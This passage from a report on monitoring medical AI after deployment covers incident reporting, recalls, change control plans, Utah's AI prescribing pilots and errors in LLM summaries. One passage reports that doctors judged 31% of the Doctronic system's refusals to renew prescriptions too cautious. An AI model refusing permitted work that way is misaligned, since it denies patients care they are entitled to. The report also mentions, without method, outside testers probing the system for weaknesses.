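The lack of a publicly reported success so far is only weak evidence against independent monitoring. Assess-AI is about two years old, and ECRI is still recruiting hospitals. A registry may also have helped a hospital correct a threshold without this becoming public. Registries could make their value much easier to judge by publishing the number of alarms they raise, the number that hospitals investigate, and the number that turn out to be real faults.

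## Incident reports and the exchange of performance data

When one hospital finds a fault in an AI system, patients elsewhere benefit only if the hospital tells somebody. Hospitals usually do this by filing an incident report, a notice to a developer, regulator or safety body that a device may have caused or nearly caused harm.

### One missed diagnosis

On 18 January 2019, a patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. The result was negative, but the patient later developed serious chest pain, and another CT scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst rather than the software. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025),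 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found the case in the FDA's public database, where it was listed as an injury.

In this case the information got through, but it could have stopped at any of five points:

1. **Somebody has to notice the miss.** This patient came back with symptoms. Others recover anyway, or go to a different hospital whose doctors never see the first result.
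2. **Somebody has to connect it to the AI.** A doctor may blame a blurred scan or the colleague who read it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to recognise the device's role as one reason why incidents go unreported. Others are that staff don't know how to report and that many workplaces have no habit of reporting.
3. **The hospital has to tell the developer.** American hospitals must tell developers about deaths and serious injuries related to a device, but not about a miss that a colleague caught in time.
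4. **The developer has to reproduce the error.** For this it needs the original scan, the software version and settings, the output and the later diagnosis. It can't do it if the hospital has deleted the records or if the old version no longer runs.
5. **Other hospitals have to hear about it.** A developer that finds a fault in its product can warn every customer. If it blames a person, as HeartFlow did, other hospitals may learn of the case only by searching a public database.

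If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, other hospitals would hear about only one miss in six.

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer can take years to be discovered. A hospital that keeps logs only for the legal minimum will often have none from the time of the error to send the developer.

### What each party needs from the others

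| Information | Who has it | Who needs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Hospital, and the developer if the product runs in its cloud | Developer, independent monitor | Reproducing errors, counting flags |
| Version numbers and settings | Developer, and the hospital if the product displays them | Hospital, monitor, regulator | Linking a rise in errors to an update |
| Notices of changes to the AI | Developer | Hospital, monitor | Retesting the system |
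| Notices of changes to scanners and blood tests | Hospital | Developer, monitor | Explaining a sudden change in outputs |
| Reference results | Hospital, other hospitals, cancer registries | Developer, monitor | Telling correct outputs from errors |
| Subgroup performance | Nobody, until somebody combines outputs, diagnoses and patient details | All parties | Finding patients for whom the system works badly |
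| Incidents | The hospital where they happened | Developer, regulator, other users | Spotting a repeated fault |
| Corrective actions | Developer | Every hospital with the product, regulator | Removing the fault everywhere |

Subgroup performance is the hardest of these to obtain, because it requires three kinds of data that may be in different places. Version numbers should be the easiest, but the FDA's public database has no field for them, though it has fields for model, catalogue and lot numbers. A developer can put the software version in the written description, but then nobody can simply sort the reports by version to see whether misses began with an update.

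AMIA (2025), the American professional association for health informatics, told the FDA that developers should disclose updates, shifts in performance and corrective actions. These disclosures would give hospitals much of what they need from developers. Developers also need hospitals to tell them about equipment changes, such as the mammography upgrade described earlier.

### Where the reports go

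In the United States, reports go into the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Developers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the developer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

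FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device fails or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused them, and the database has no figures on how often each device is used.

The FDA has been replacing MAUDE with a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It launched the platform in March 2026 and planned to include devices by the end of May. It promised to publish reports in real time, so hospitals may see them sooner. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the platform has sorting and charting tools that MAUDE lacks, but that companies' duties to submit reports have not changed. The platform still cannot include events that nobody reported.

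Some reports also combine many events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found companies increasingly file such summaries under exemptions that the FDA never made public. About 11% of the summary reports were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covered medical devices in general, so it does not show how many of the hidden events involved AI.

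In the United Kingdom, patients and clinicians can report suspected problems with a device, including software, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 for doctors to report drug reactions. Health staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland report device problems to their own national bodies. Yellow Card reports are voluntary, but developers have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Patients can report a problem with AI only if they know that AI was involved, and a patient whose bleed was missed may not know that software sorted the scans. Staff may also stop reporting if they never hear what happened next. The National Commission on AI in healthcare has discussed giving them better feedback, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025).

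In the European Union, device law requires developers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act requires similar reports for high-risk AI, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. If a program missed skin cancer far more often in patients with dark skin, for example, the developer would report the resulting injuries under device law and might have to report the discrimination under Article 73. Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, probably won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

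### ECRI's Problem Reporting Network

ECRI has taken reports of device problems since 1972. In August 2026, it extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network is free and confidential, and it accepts reports about AI tools that the FDA does not regulate as devices. By November, it had begun receiving AI reports, according to Health Data Management.

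ECRI's staff sort and investigate each report, then tell the person who sent it what they found. If they believe a product is hazardous, they notify the developer and encourage it to fix the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They can also issue a hazard report to hospitals and regulators. This gets around the fifth stopping point, because ECRI can warn other hospitals even if the developer does not. But ECRI cannot force a developer to hand over its records or change its product, and the network still depends on somebody noticing the error and deciding to report it.

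A small survey by ECRI suggests that people often fail to notice AI errors. Of 124 respondents, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. The other 35% were unsure, although finding such errors was part of most respondents' jobs. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

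### What the FDA's reports contain

Babic and colleagues examined how well MAUDE works for AI. They linked MAUDE to 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports. They then checked how complete the reports were and compared the recorded categories with the written descriptions.

bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but in their own table the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%. The reports are highly concentrated by either figure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern, with reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

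This concentration is not evidence that the two products are unsafe. Both may have many users, and their makers may be more careful than most about reporting. Many of the reports on the Dario monitor described mistakes by users, one of whom used an expired cartridge of test strips. A patient monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

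The reports also lacked detail. None included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% omitted the occupation of the person who reported it. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% had no date and 13% omitted the occupation. Companies could not always fill the gaps. In one Dario case the user refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another the user never replied.

Some categories were misleading. Two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths, but their descriptions indicated no link between the death and the device. Babic and colleagues also object to classing the HeartFlow case as an injury, because an analyst made the mistake. That objection seems too strict, since by their own account of the FDA's rules, user error can make an event reportable, and the patient received a wrong result whoever was responsible. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the product would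 want to know about analysts' errors as well as the device's.

### What recalls add

A recall is a stronger signal than a single report because it means a company has acted. The company may fix the product where it is instead of withdrawing it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single problem could count several times.

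This study, cited earlier, found 182 recall events among 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This comparison can exaggerate early recalls, because a device cleared in 2023 has not had time for a late one. Allowing for the shorter follow-up, the researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two fifths of the devices recalled within five years had their first recall in the first year.

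Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and specialty. This does not establish that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because the analysis did not adjust for how many units were in use or whether the product contained hardware. For example, a CT scanner with one AI feature is on the FDA's list, and it could be recalled for a fault in its moving table that is unrelated to AI.

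*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that concern. Of the 903 devices in the study, companies had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with no information about studies. In a statistical model that also included hardware and reported problems, missing information about studies was associated with an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. A link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible, but these data can't separate it well from other differences between products.

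Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither, though some matches may have failed because a product had a different name in another country. A hospital that checked both sources would still have found nothing on about half of the recalled devices. Of all the devices, recalled or not, 77 appeared in at least one source, but only 16 appeared in both.

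Recall figures also miss some repairs. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count would not include a fault that a developer quietly fixed in its next version. Hospitals might install the fix without learning that they should re-examine earlier patients.

### Why gradual decline rarely produces a report

A decline in accuracy is hard to detect from incident reports, because each report describes a single event and a decline is a change in how often such events happen. At the hospital in the earlier examples, with 60 cases of a disease a year, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% means one extra miss every two months. Each extra miss looks like those that would have happened anyway. If the product's instructions give a sensitivity of 90%, a doctor may reasonably regard any single miss as normal.

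Errors in risk predictions are even harder to report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction could still be correct, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device predicts an 80% chance for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. No single patient's record would reveal this, and the FDA's rules do not define it as an event to report.

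The rules also do not cover a system that is merely useless. Doctors who find that a triage tool does not help may start ignoring it. Nobody has been injured and nothing has broken, so neither the doctors nor the developer has any obvious reason to file a report.

Babic and colleagues propose that developers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check performance in different groups of patients. This is better suited to detecting gradual declines in performance than waiting for injuries. But developers often don't know when a hospital's patients or equipment have changed, so the proposal would also need to require hospitals to tell them.

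### Obstacles to sharing, and partial remedies

Privacy law makes hospitals cautious about sending patient data to a company, but it can permit them to do so for incident reports. American privacy rules allow hospitals to give patient information to the company responsible for an FDA-regulated product for safety purposes, and EU data protection law allows the use of health data to keep medical devices safe where other legislation provides for it. Large, routine transfers are harder to justify, and removing names does not always make patients anonymous. Software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a head scan, and a rare disease can identify a patient in a small town.

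One remedy is to keep the data at each hospital, where software compares the AI's outputs with the diagnoses and sends out only totals. If three hospitals report that the AI found 54 of 60 bleeds, 45 of 50 and 27 of 40, a monitor can calculate an overall sensitivity of 84% and see that the third hospital, at 68%, has a problem. But the totals don't show the cause, and the developer still needs some of the 13 scans with missed bleeds to reproduce the problem. Outsiders also can't check whether the third hospital labelled its scans correctly. And somebody has to maintain the local software, or the hospital may lose data, as one NHS trust did in the FAMOS trial.

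Developers have a reason to withhold details of training data, settings and errors, because these may help competitors. The FDA replaces trade secrets in public reports with a code, so readers may not see the detail that would explain a fault.

A hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can require a version number with every output, notice before each update, access to the logs, and the right to share its results with regulators and other users. ECRI's chief executive also wants suppliers to disclose the data used to develop and test a device, in a format like a nutrition label. Contracts are probably the quickest remedy because they need no new law. But a small hospital may have to accept the developer's standard terms, and a right to share results helps only if the hospital uses it.

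Fear of lawsuits affects both developers and hospitals. Under FDA rules, a report is not an admission that the device or the reporter caused harm, but lawyers can still read it and start asking questions. Morgan Lewis warns companies that easier searches may lead to more such questions, and advises them to watch how their products appear in the new database. Hospitals in the United States can also share safety analyses with Patient Safety Organizations, one of which ECRI runs jointly with a medication safety institute. Federal law generally keeps these analyses out of court, so staff can be more candid, but the same confidentiality limits what other hospitals can learn.

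Even hospitals willing to share data may measure performance differently. Suppose a program is tested on 100 bleeds, 70 large and 30 tiny, and detects 66 of the large ones and 18 of the tiny ones. A hospital that counts every bleed will report a sensitivity of 84%, while one that counts only large bleeds will report 94%. Both figures are correct, but combining or comparing them would be misleading.

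AMIA recommends shared data standards and clear definitions, and the definitions matter more. Of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 559 conformed to DICOM, the common standard for medical images. The standard helps one company's software read another company's scans, but it does not define which bleeds count as missed. Clinicians would have to agree on that definition for each use and revise it when practice changes.

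### Linking use to harm

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should collect and connect information on which organisations have adopted an AI system, how people use it, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They focus on general-purpose language models but think most of their recommendations apply to other AI too.

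The proposal would supply the usage figures that MAUDE lacks. Suppose one bleed detector has 40 incident reports from 4 million scans, and another has 20 from 500,000. The second has fewer reports in total but four times as many per scan: 40 per million, compared with 10 per million for the first.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin with basic figures, such as the number of users and the amount of use in each sector and region, and request more as they learn what is useful. Companies could supply the data voluntarily, or the law could require it, on the model of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which can make businesses answer its surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Compulsory requests avoid this problem by covering every company, but the government has to know enough about the technology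 to ask for the right data.

The paper acknowledges difficulties, including users' privacy, the cost of compliance and the commercial value of usage figures. It also warns that when governments promise companies full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. It is a position paper and does not test whether linked data would reduce harm.

Medicine could adopt part of the proposal fairly easily. Developers in the EU already have to estimate how many patients their devices serve, but the estimates go into periodic reports that hospitals generally can't see. Publishing them alongside the number of reported incidents would allow rough comparisons between products, though a developer that made reporting easy could look worse than one that discouraged it. To compare accuracy, a government would have to link usage records to patients' diagnoses, which is much harder.

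## Acting on results: suspension, updates and staged authorisation

A hospital usually has to respond to an alarm before it knows the cause, so it risks either suspending a sound system that benefits patients or letting a faulty one continue to make errors.

### From the alarm to the cause

The hospital should first check the monitoring itself, because a broken data link can look like a fall in accuracy. It can then repeat the measurement on new patients, since retesting the same ones would give the same result. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will give two in a row, on separate data, only 0.25% of the time.

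A hospital that sees 60 cases of a disease a year needs four months to collect another 20. If the suspected errors could kill, it has to protect patients before it has confirmed the problem.

Stored scans can narrow down the cause, provided the hospital kept them and the old software still runs.

| Comparison | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Old scans, current version | The answers differ from those given at the time | The software or its settings |
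| New scans, previous version | Far fewer errors | The update |
| New scans, sorted by scanner | The errors cluster on one scanner | That scanner or its image processing |
| All of these | No difference | The patients or clinical practice |

In the meantime, the hospital can stop using the system for the affected group of patients or have a second person check the cases the system clears. It can also run the system silently, so that clinicians no longer see the outputs but the hospital still collects the data it needs to test a repair.

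When a system develops a fault, patients it has already assessed may need to be reassessed. A radiologist reads every scan that RAPID ICH analyses, and so should catch most of the bleeds it misses. If nobody checks a system's negative results, the hospital may have to recall every patient the system has cleared since the fault began.

### Who may stop a system

A hospital can stop using a tool at any time, but someone on duty needs the authority to do it, including at night and on weekends. A sensible rule would let any senior clinician on duty switch a tool off, but let only the person in charge of clinical safety switch it back on. A developer can withdraw a version or, if the product runs in the developer's cloud, disable it for every customer at once.

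Regulators can step in when a developer does not. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device, and tell users to stop using it, if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. European and British regulators can also restrict or withdraw dangerous devices. These powers are poorly suited to gradual decline, because a detector whose sensitivity has slipped from 90% to 84% may never look dangerous enough to justify using them. An independent monitor can usually only publish a warning.

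Returning to working without AI can be hard. According to the MHRA, participants at the AI Airlock workshop in February 2026 pointed out that staffing and workflows adapt to a system and that services come to depend on electronic records. Suppose a breast screening service has two radiologists read each of 50,000 mammograms a year, then replaces one of them with AI. If it later suspends the AI, it must find people for about 1,000 extra readings a week, and the radiologists who used to do them may have left. A hospital should plan how it would run the service without AI before it cuts staff. Participants were also unsure whether the developer or the hospital should be responsible for keeping the service running.

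### Choosing a repair

| Problem | Usual repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have shifted, but the ranking is intact | New threshold | The scanner upgrade that tripled recalls in breast screening |
| Predicted risks are too high or too low | Recalibration | EuroSCORE, which came to predict nearly three times too many deaths |
| The ranking has worsened | Retraining | Kopanitsa's imaging system, whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 |
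| An update caused the fault | Earlier version | A detector that raises far more false alarms after an update |
| No repair works, or the benefit is too small | Withdrawal | A sepsis model that mostly flags patients already on antibiotics |

A new threshold is the quickest of these, but it only trades missed cases against false alarms. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks with a formula:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

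The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Changing a raises or lowers every predicted risk, and changing b makes the predictions more or less extreme. The calibration slope of Kopanitsa's ward system fell to 0.71, which means its predictions had become too extreme. With b set to 0.71 and a to 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 83% and one of 10% becomes 17%, while the AUROC stays the same.

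Recalibration estimates only two numbers, while retraining can change millions. Recalibration therefore needs data from fewer patients and is less likely to change the model in unexpected ways, so it is the better choice when the model still ranks patients as well as it did before. A hospital can do either only if the product allows it. Under EU device law, a hospital that modifies a product in a way that could affect its compliance can take on the developer's legal duties.

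Returning to an earlier version (rollback) also carries a risk, because it may undo something the update fixed. In the comparison of two bleed detection prototypes, going back to the earlier one would have removed 22 false alarms but missed 11 more bleeds. The earlier version must also still work with the hospital's current scanners and records.

### How an update can do harm

Retraining is risky when the model has influenced its own training data. In the earlier blood pressure example, treatment prevented 30 of the 50 events among 100 flagged patients, so a model retrained on the records learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If it alerts doctors only when the risk is above 30%, it stops flagging these patients, doctors stop treating them early, and the 30 events are no longer prevented.

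A test on the same records would not reveal the problem, because the new version's predictions would match them well. The developer needs to include patients whose care the model did not influence, such as those treated before the hospital introduced it or a random group whose alerts the hospital withheld.

An update can also raise average performance while harming a subgroup. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with a disease belong to a minority, and the old version finds 85% of cases in both groups. The new version finds 90% in the majority and 60% in the minority. Overall sensitivity rises from 85% to 87%, but missed cases in the minority rise from 15 to 40.

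Many small changes can add up to a different device. If a developer may release any update that loses no more than one percentage point of sensitivity, five updates could reduce a product's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, even though each would pass. Comparing every update with the originally authorised version would prevent this. If the limit were two points below that version, the third such update would fail.

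Workshop participants wanted developers to track the combined effect of updates in this way. They also worried about changes that accuracy tests would miss, such as new wording or a new place in the workflow that gradually leads clinicians to rely less on their own judgement.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a plan, agreed with the regulator in advance, that lets a developer make specified updates without a new application. The developer proposes it. As minutes from the MHRA describe, it covers the planned modifications, the methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for a bleed detector might look like this:

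| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new scans from adults, taken on scanner models already covered |
| Test method | Both versions analyse the same 2,000 scans, including 400 bleeds, which the developer never uses for training |
| Acceptance limits | Sensitivity and specificity at most 2 points below the authorised version, and at most 5 points below in any named group |
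| Monitoring | Weekly flag counts at each hospital, and expert re-reading of a sample one month after release |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version within a day if flags at a hospital double without a known reason |

If an update meets the limits, the developer can release it. If it fails, the developer has to abandon it or apply for authorisation in the usual way. A PCCP can't cover a change to the intended purpose, such as extending this product to children.

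The limits work only if the test data include enough cases in each group. If the 2,000 scans include 30 bleeds in patients under 40, a sensitivity of 90% in that group has a margin of error of almost 11 points, so a 5-point limit would offer little protection. Running both versions on the same scans makes the comparison more precise, but 30 bleeds are still very few.

The workshop participants thought a plan should state when the developer would roll back to an earlier version, how it would number and retire versions, and how it would inform users. If a safety problem leads to a rollback, the developer should also include the problem in its post-market surveillance.

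### PCCPs in the United States, the EU and the UK

The United States is furthest ahead on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The FDA developed the idea, as the NHS notes in its guidance on digital regulations. Congress wrote PCCPs into device law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later. The agency reviews the plan together with the device application.

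EU device law has no formal PCCP yet, though the European Commission's proposed reform would introduce one. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer specified it in advance and included it in the original assessment. This rule will apply to medical devices only from August 2028.

The UK's device regulations do not provide for PCCPs either. The MHRA supports them, but its guidance is general and was still untried at the time of the workshop. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, found that the current British framework makes it hard to update AI models promptly, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

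### Two difficult cases at the AI Airlock

Workshop participants disagreed about how much a PCCP should cover. Some thought a regulator should be involved in most changes, while others thought even significant changes could get lighter oversight. They tested their views on real products.

DeepX AI's Dermosight helps clinicians assess skin lesions that might be cancer, using images taken with special equipment in pharmacies. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the tool could work less well for patients with darker skin, and its average performance might not show this. Training a model to perform reliably in every group might take ten times as much data as the UK can supply. DeepX could restrict the tool to the patients it has data for, or train it on foreign or synthetic images, but regulators have not confirmed that they will accept such images.

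DeepX wanted a PCCP that would let it retrain the model as better data arrived. Participants supported this in principle, as long as performance stayed within set limits and the intended purpose did not change. They also warned that synthetic images could amplify bias. The source of the test images seems more important than the source of the training images. If DeepX trained the model on foreign images but tested it on enough British patients with darker skin, the regulator would have direct evidence of how well the model worked for them.

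Participants found it harder to agree on what should trigger such an update. Surveillance might show that the tool was missing cancers in darker skin, and a PCCP could specify retraining in response. But PCCPs are generally meant for planned improvements rather than device failures, and this update would be both a planned improvement and a response to a failure. Participants wanted the regulator to clarify whether a developer could update the product without a new submission once a preset threshold was crossed.

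The developers of Eye2Gene, the research tool for inherited eye diseases, will want to add genes as scientists link more of them to these diseases. Participants discussed whether each new gene would change the intended use and make the tool a new product, or could be a planned change under a PCCP. They agreed that a gene outside the original plan, or one without enough evidence, would need a new assessment.

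For a rare gene, there may never be much evidence. If only five confirmed patients were available and the tool identified the gene in all five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. Adding a gene can also change the results for patients with other genes, because the tool then has one more possible answer, so each update also needs a test on the old genes.

That test needs a stable set of cases to compare versions, but a fixed set becomes less representative as the tool expands. Participants expected developers to update the test set too, which makes it harder to tell whether a better score comes from a better tool or an easier test. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old cases as a separate set and reporting scores on both sets.

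### Staged authorisation in Utah

Under staged authorisation, a regulator first allows a system to be used under close supervision, then reduces that supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes drugs. The state's AI policy office and its licensing division can jointly relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions.

| Pilot | What the AI does | A clinician approves in advance | Later checks |
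|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs | The first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | Reviews after the event, then random samples |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions | The first 250 requests | The next 1,000 after the event, then samples |
| Nolla Health | Issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels | Every prescription for the first 100 patients | Daily reviews in a second stage covering 500 patients, then a weekly sample |

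Doctronic's system asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, then renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required a doctor to approve renewals for the first 250 patients in total. With 191 drugs on the list, that could have meant one or two cases per drug. The state later changed the requirement to 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, a clear improvement.

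Nolla's pilot involves more clinical responsibility because the AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one. The pilot began in autumn 2026 and runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system chooses from a list of approved treatments using photographs of the face and structured questions. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

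The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently. Under its stricter scheme for pilots of this kind, two independent doctors approve every prescription at first. To advance, the company must show at least 95% agreement with the doctors and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases". The checks then become weekly, and later monthly on at least 10% of prescriptions.

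A requirement based only on the number of patients lets a poor system advance. An agreement threshold helps, but agreement must be measured over enough cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach 95% agreement in about 18% of trials with 100 patients, but in fewer than 1% of trials with 500. Legion's thresholds are higher, at more than 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

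It is also unclear how federal law applies. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so Nolla's system may still be a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's office says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority.

### What 100 error-free cases can rule out

Suppose that doctors find no errors at all in Nolla's first 100 patients. The highest error rate, p, that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from:

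(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Here n is the number of cases. For 100 cases, p is 2.95%, because a system with that error rate would make no errors in 100 cases 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by n gives roughly the same figure.

| Cases without an error | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 250 | Above about 1.2% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% |

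An error rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. That might be tolerable if the usual result were a less effective acne cream, but not if the errors included drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. The first 100 patients provide even less evidence about whether the system withholds those drugs from pregnant patients. If only five of the 100 were pregnant and the system withheld the drugs from all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of pregnant patients.

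Samples in the last stage can similarly miss rare errors. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. Sampling can reveal a large decline in performance, but the state will also depend on patients and pharmacists to report rare errors.

### Stopping a pilot, and the early results

Utah has unusually clear rules for stopping a pilot. Companies must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own until further notice, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. This works only if enough doctors are available. At three minutes per review, a company handling 1,000 prescriptions a day would suddenly need 50 hours of doctors' time a day.

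The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began, and apparently had no power to stop it. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and overall at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these decisions too cautious.

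The choice between 91% and 97% matters because the 95% that Utah describes for its newer pilots falls between them. If one approval is enough, a second opinion can only raise the figure. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, officials said doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors might not have known about it.

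Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The tuned version would approve some requests that the tested version refused, and the 91% figure would not apply to them. Doctors ought to resume approving such requests in advance before the AI handles them alone.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including the heart rhythm drug flecainide, and begun an independent evaluation. It said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because the company would measure most outcomes in later stages.

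### The British proposal

In September 2026, the UK's National Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce staged authorisation for new AI models. The MHRA compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would go into use under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in practice.

HTN adds that the early stages could take place at health care providers that can show they are ready for AI. When the commission discussed early access in March, members insisted that it should not reduce developers' responsibility to show that their products are safe and improve patients' outcomes. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations, so the scheme has no results.

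Choosing well-prepared hospitals would make the early stages safer, but the results could be better than most hospitals would get. Well-prepared hospitals probably have cleaner data and more staff to catch errors. The last supervised stage should therefore include some ordinary hospitals, with extra help for those that lack the staff to monitor the system themselves.

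## Generative AI in care

A bleed detector gives an answer experts can mark as right or wrong. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to assess because a mostly accurate summary of a patient's history can still contain a dangerous error. It can also produce different output from the same patient record.

### One record, many possible summaries

NHS Safe Summarisation uses a large language model (LLM) to turn the notes in a patient's electronic record into a structured summary for clinicians, who can edit it, add to it and rate its quality. The MHRA report on the AI Airlock workshop, where this was one of the products discussed, lists three kinds of error to measure in such summaries. The table illustrates them with an invented patient who takes a blood thinner and is allergic to penicillin.

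| Error | Example | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention, often called hallucination | The summary mentions diabetes, which is nowhere in the record | Trace every statement back to the record |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the penicillin allergy | Read the whole record and list what matters |
| Wrong emphasis | An old knee operation comes first and the blood thinner last | Decide what the next doctor most needs to know |

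Omissions from an AI-generated summary of a patient's record take the most work to find because nothing in the summary points to them. The right emphasis depends on the reader, since a surgeon and a family doctor need different things from the same record. A hospital therefore has to write down which errors it considers serious before it can count them.

An LLM can write a different summary each time it reads the same record. Software engineers normally check an update by running the same inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs. An LLM's outputs will differ even without an update, so developers have to run each record several times and compare error rates. If a tool omits a patient's allergy in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 35% chance. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the tool may then omit the allergy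 every time.

Incidents also become harder to investigate. If the developer runs the same record through the model again, it may produce a good summary, so the hospital needs to keep the text the clinician saw.

### The supplier of the underlying model

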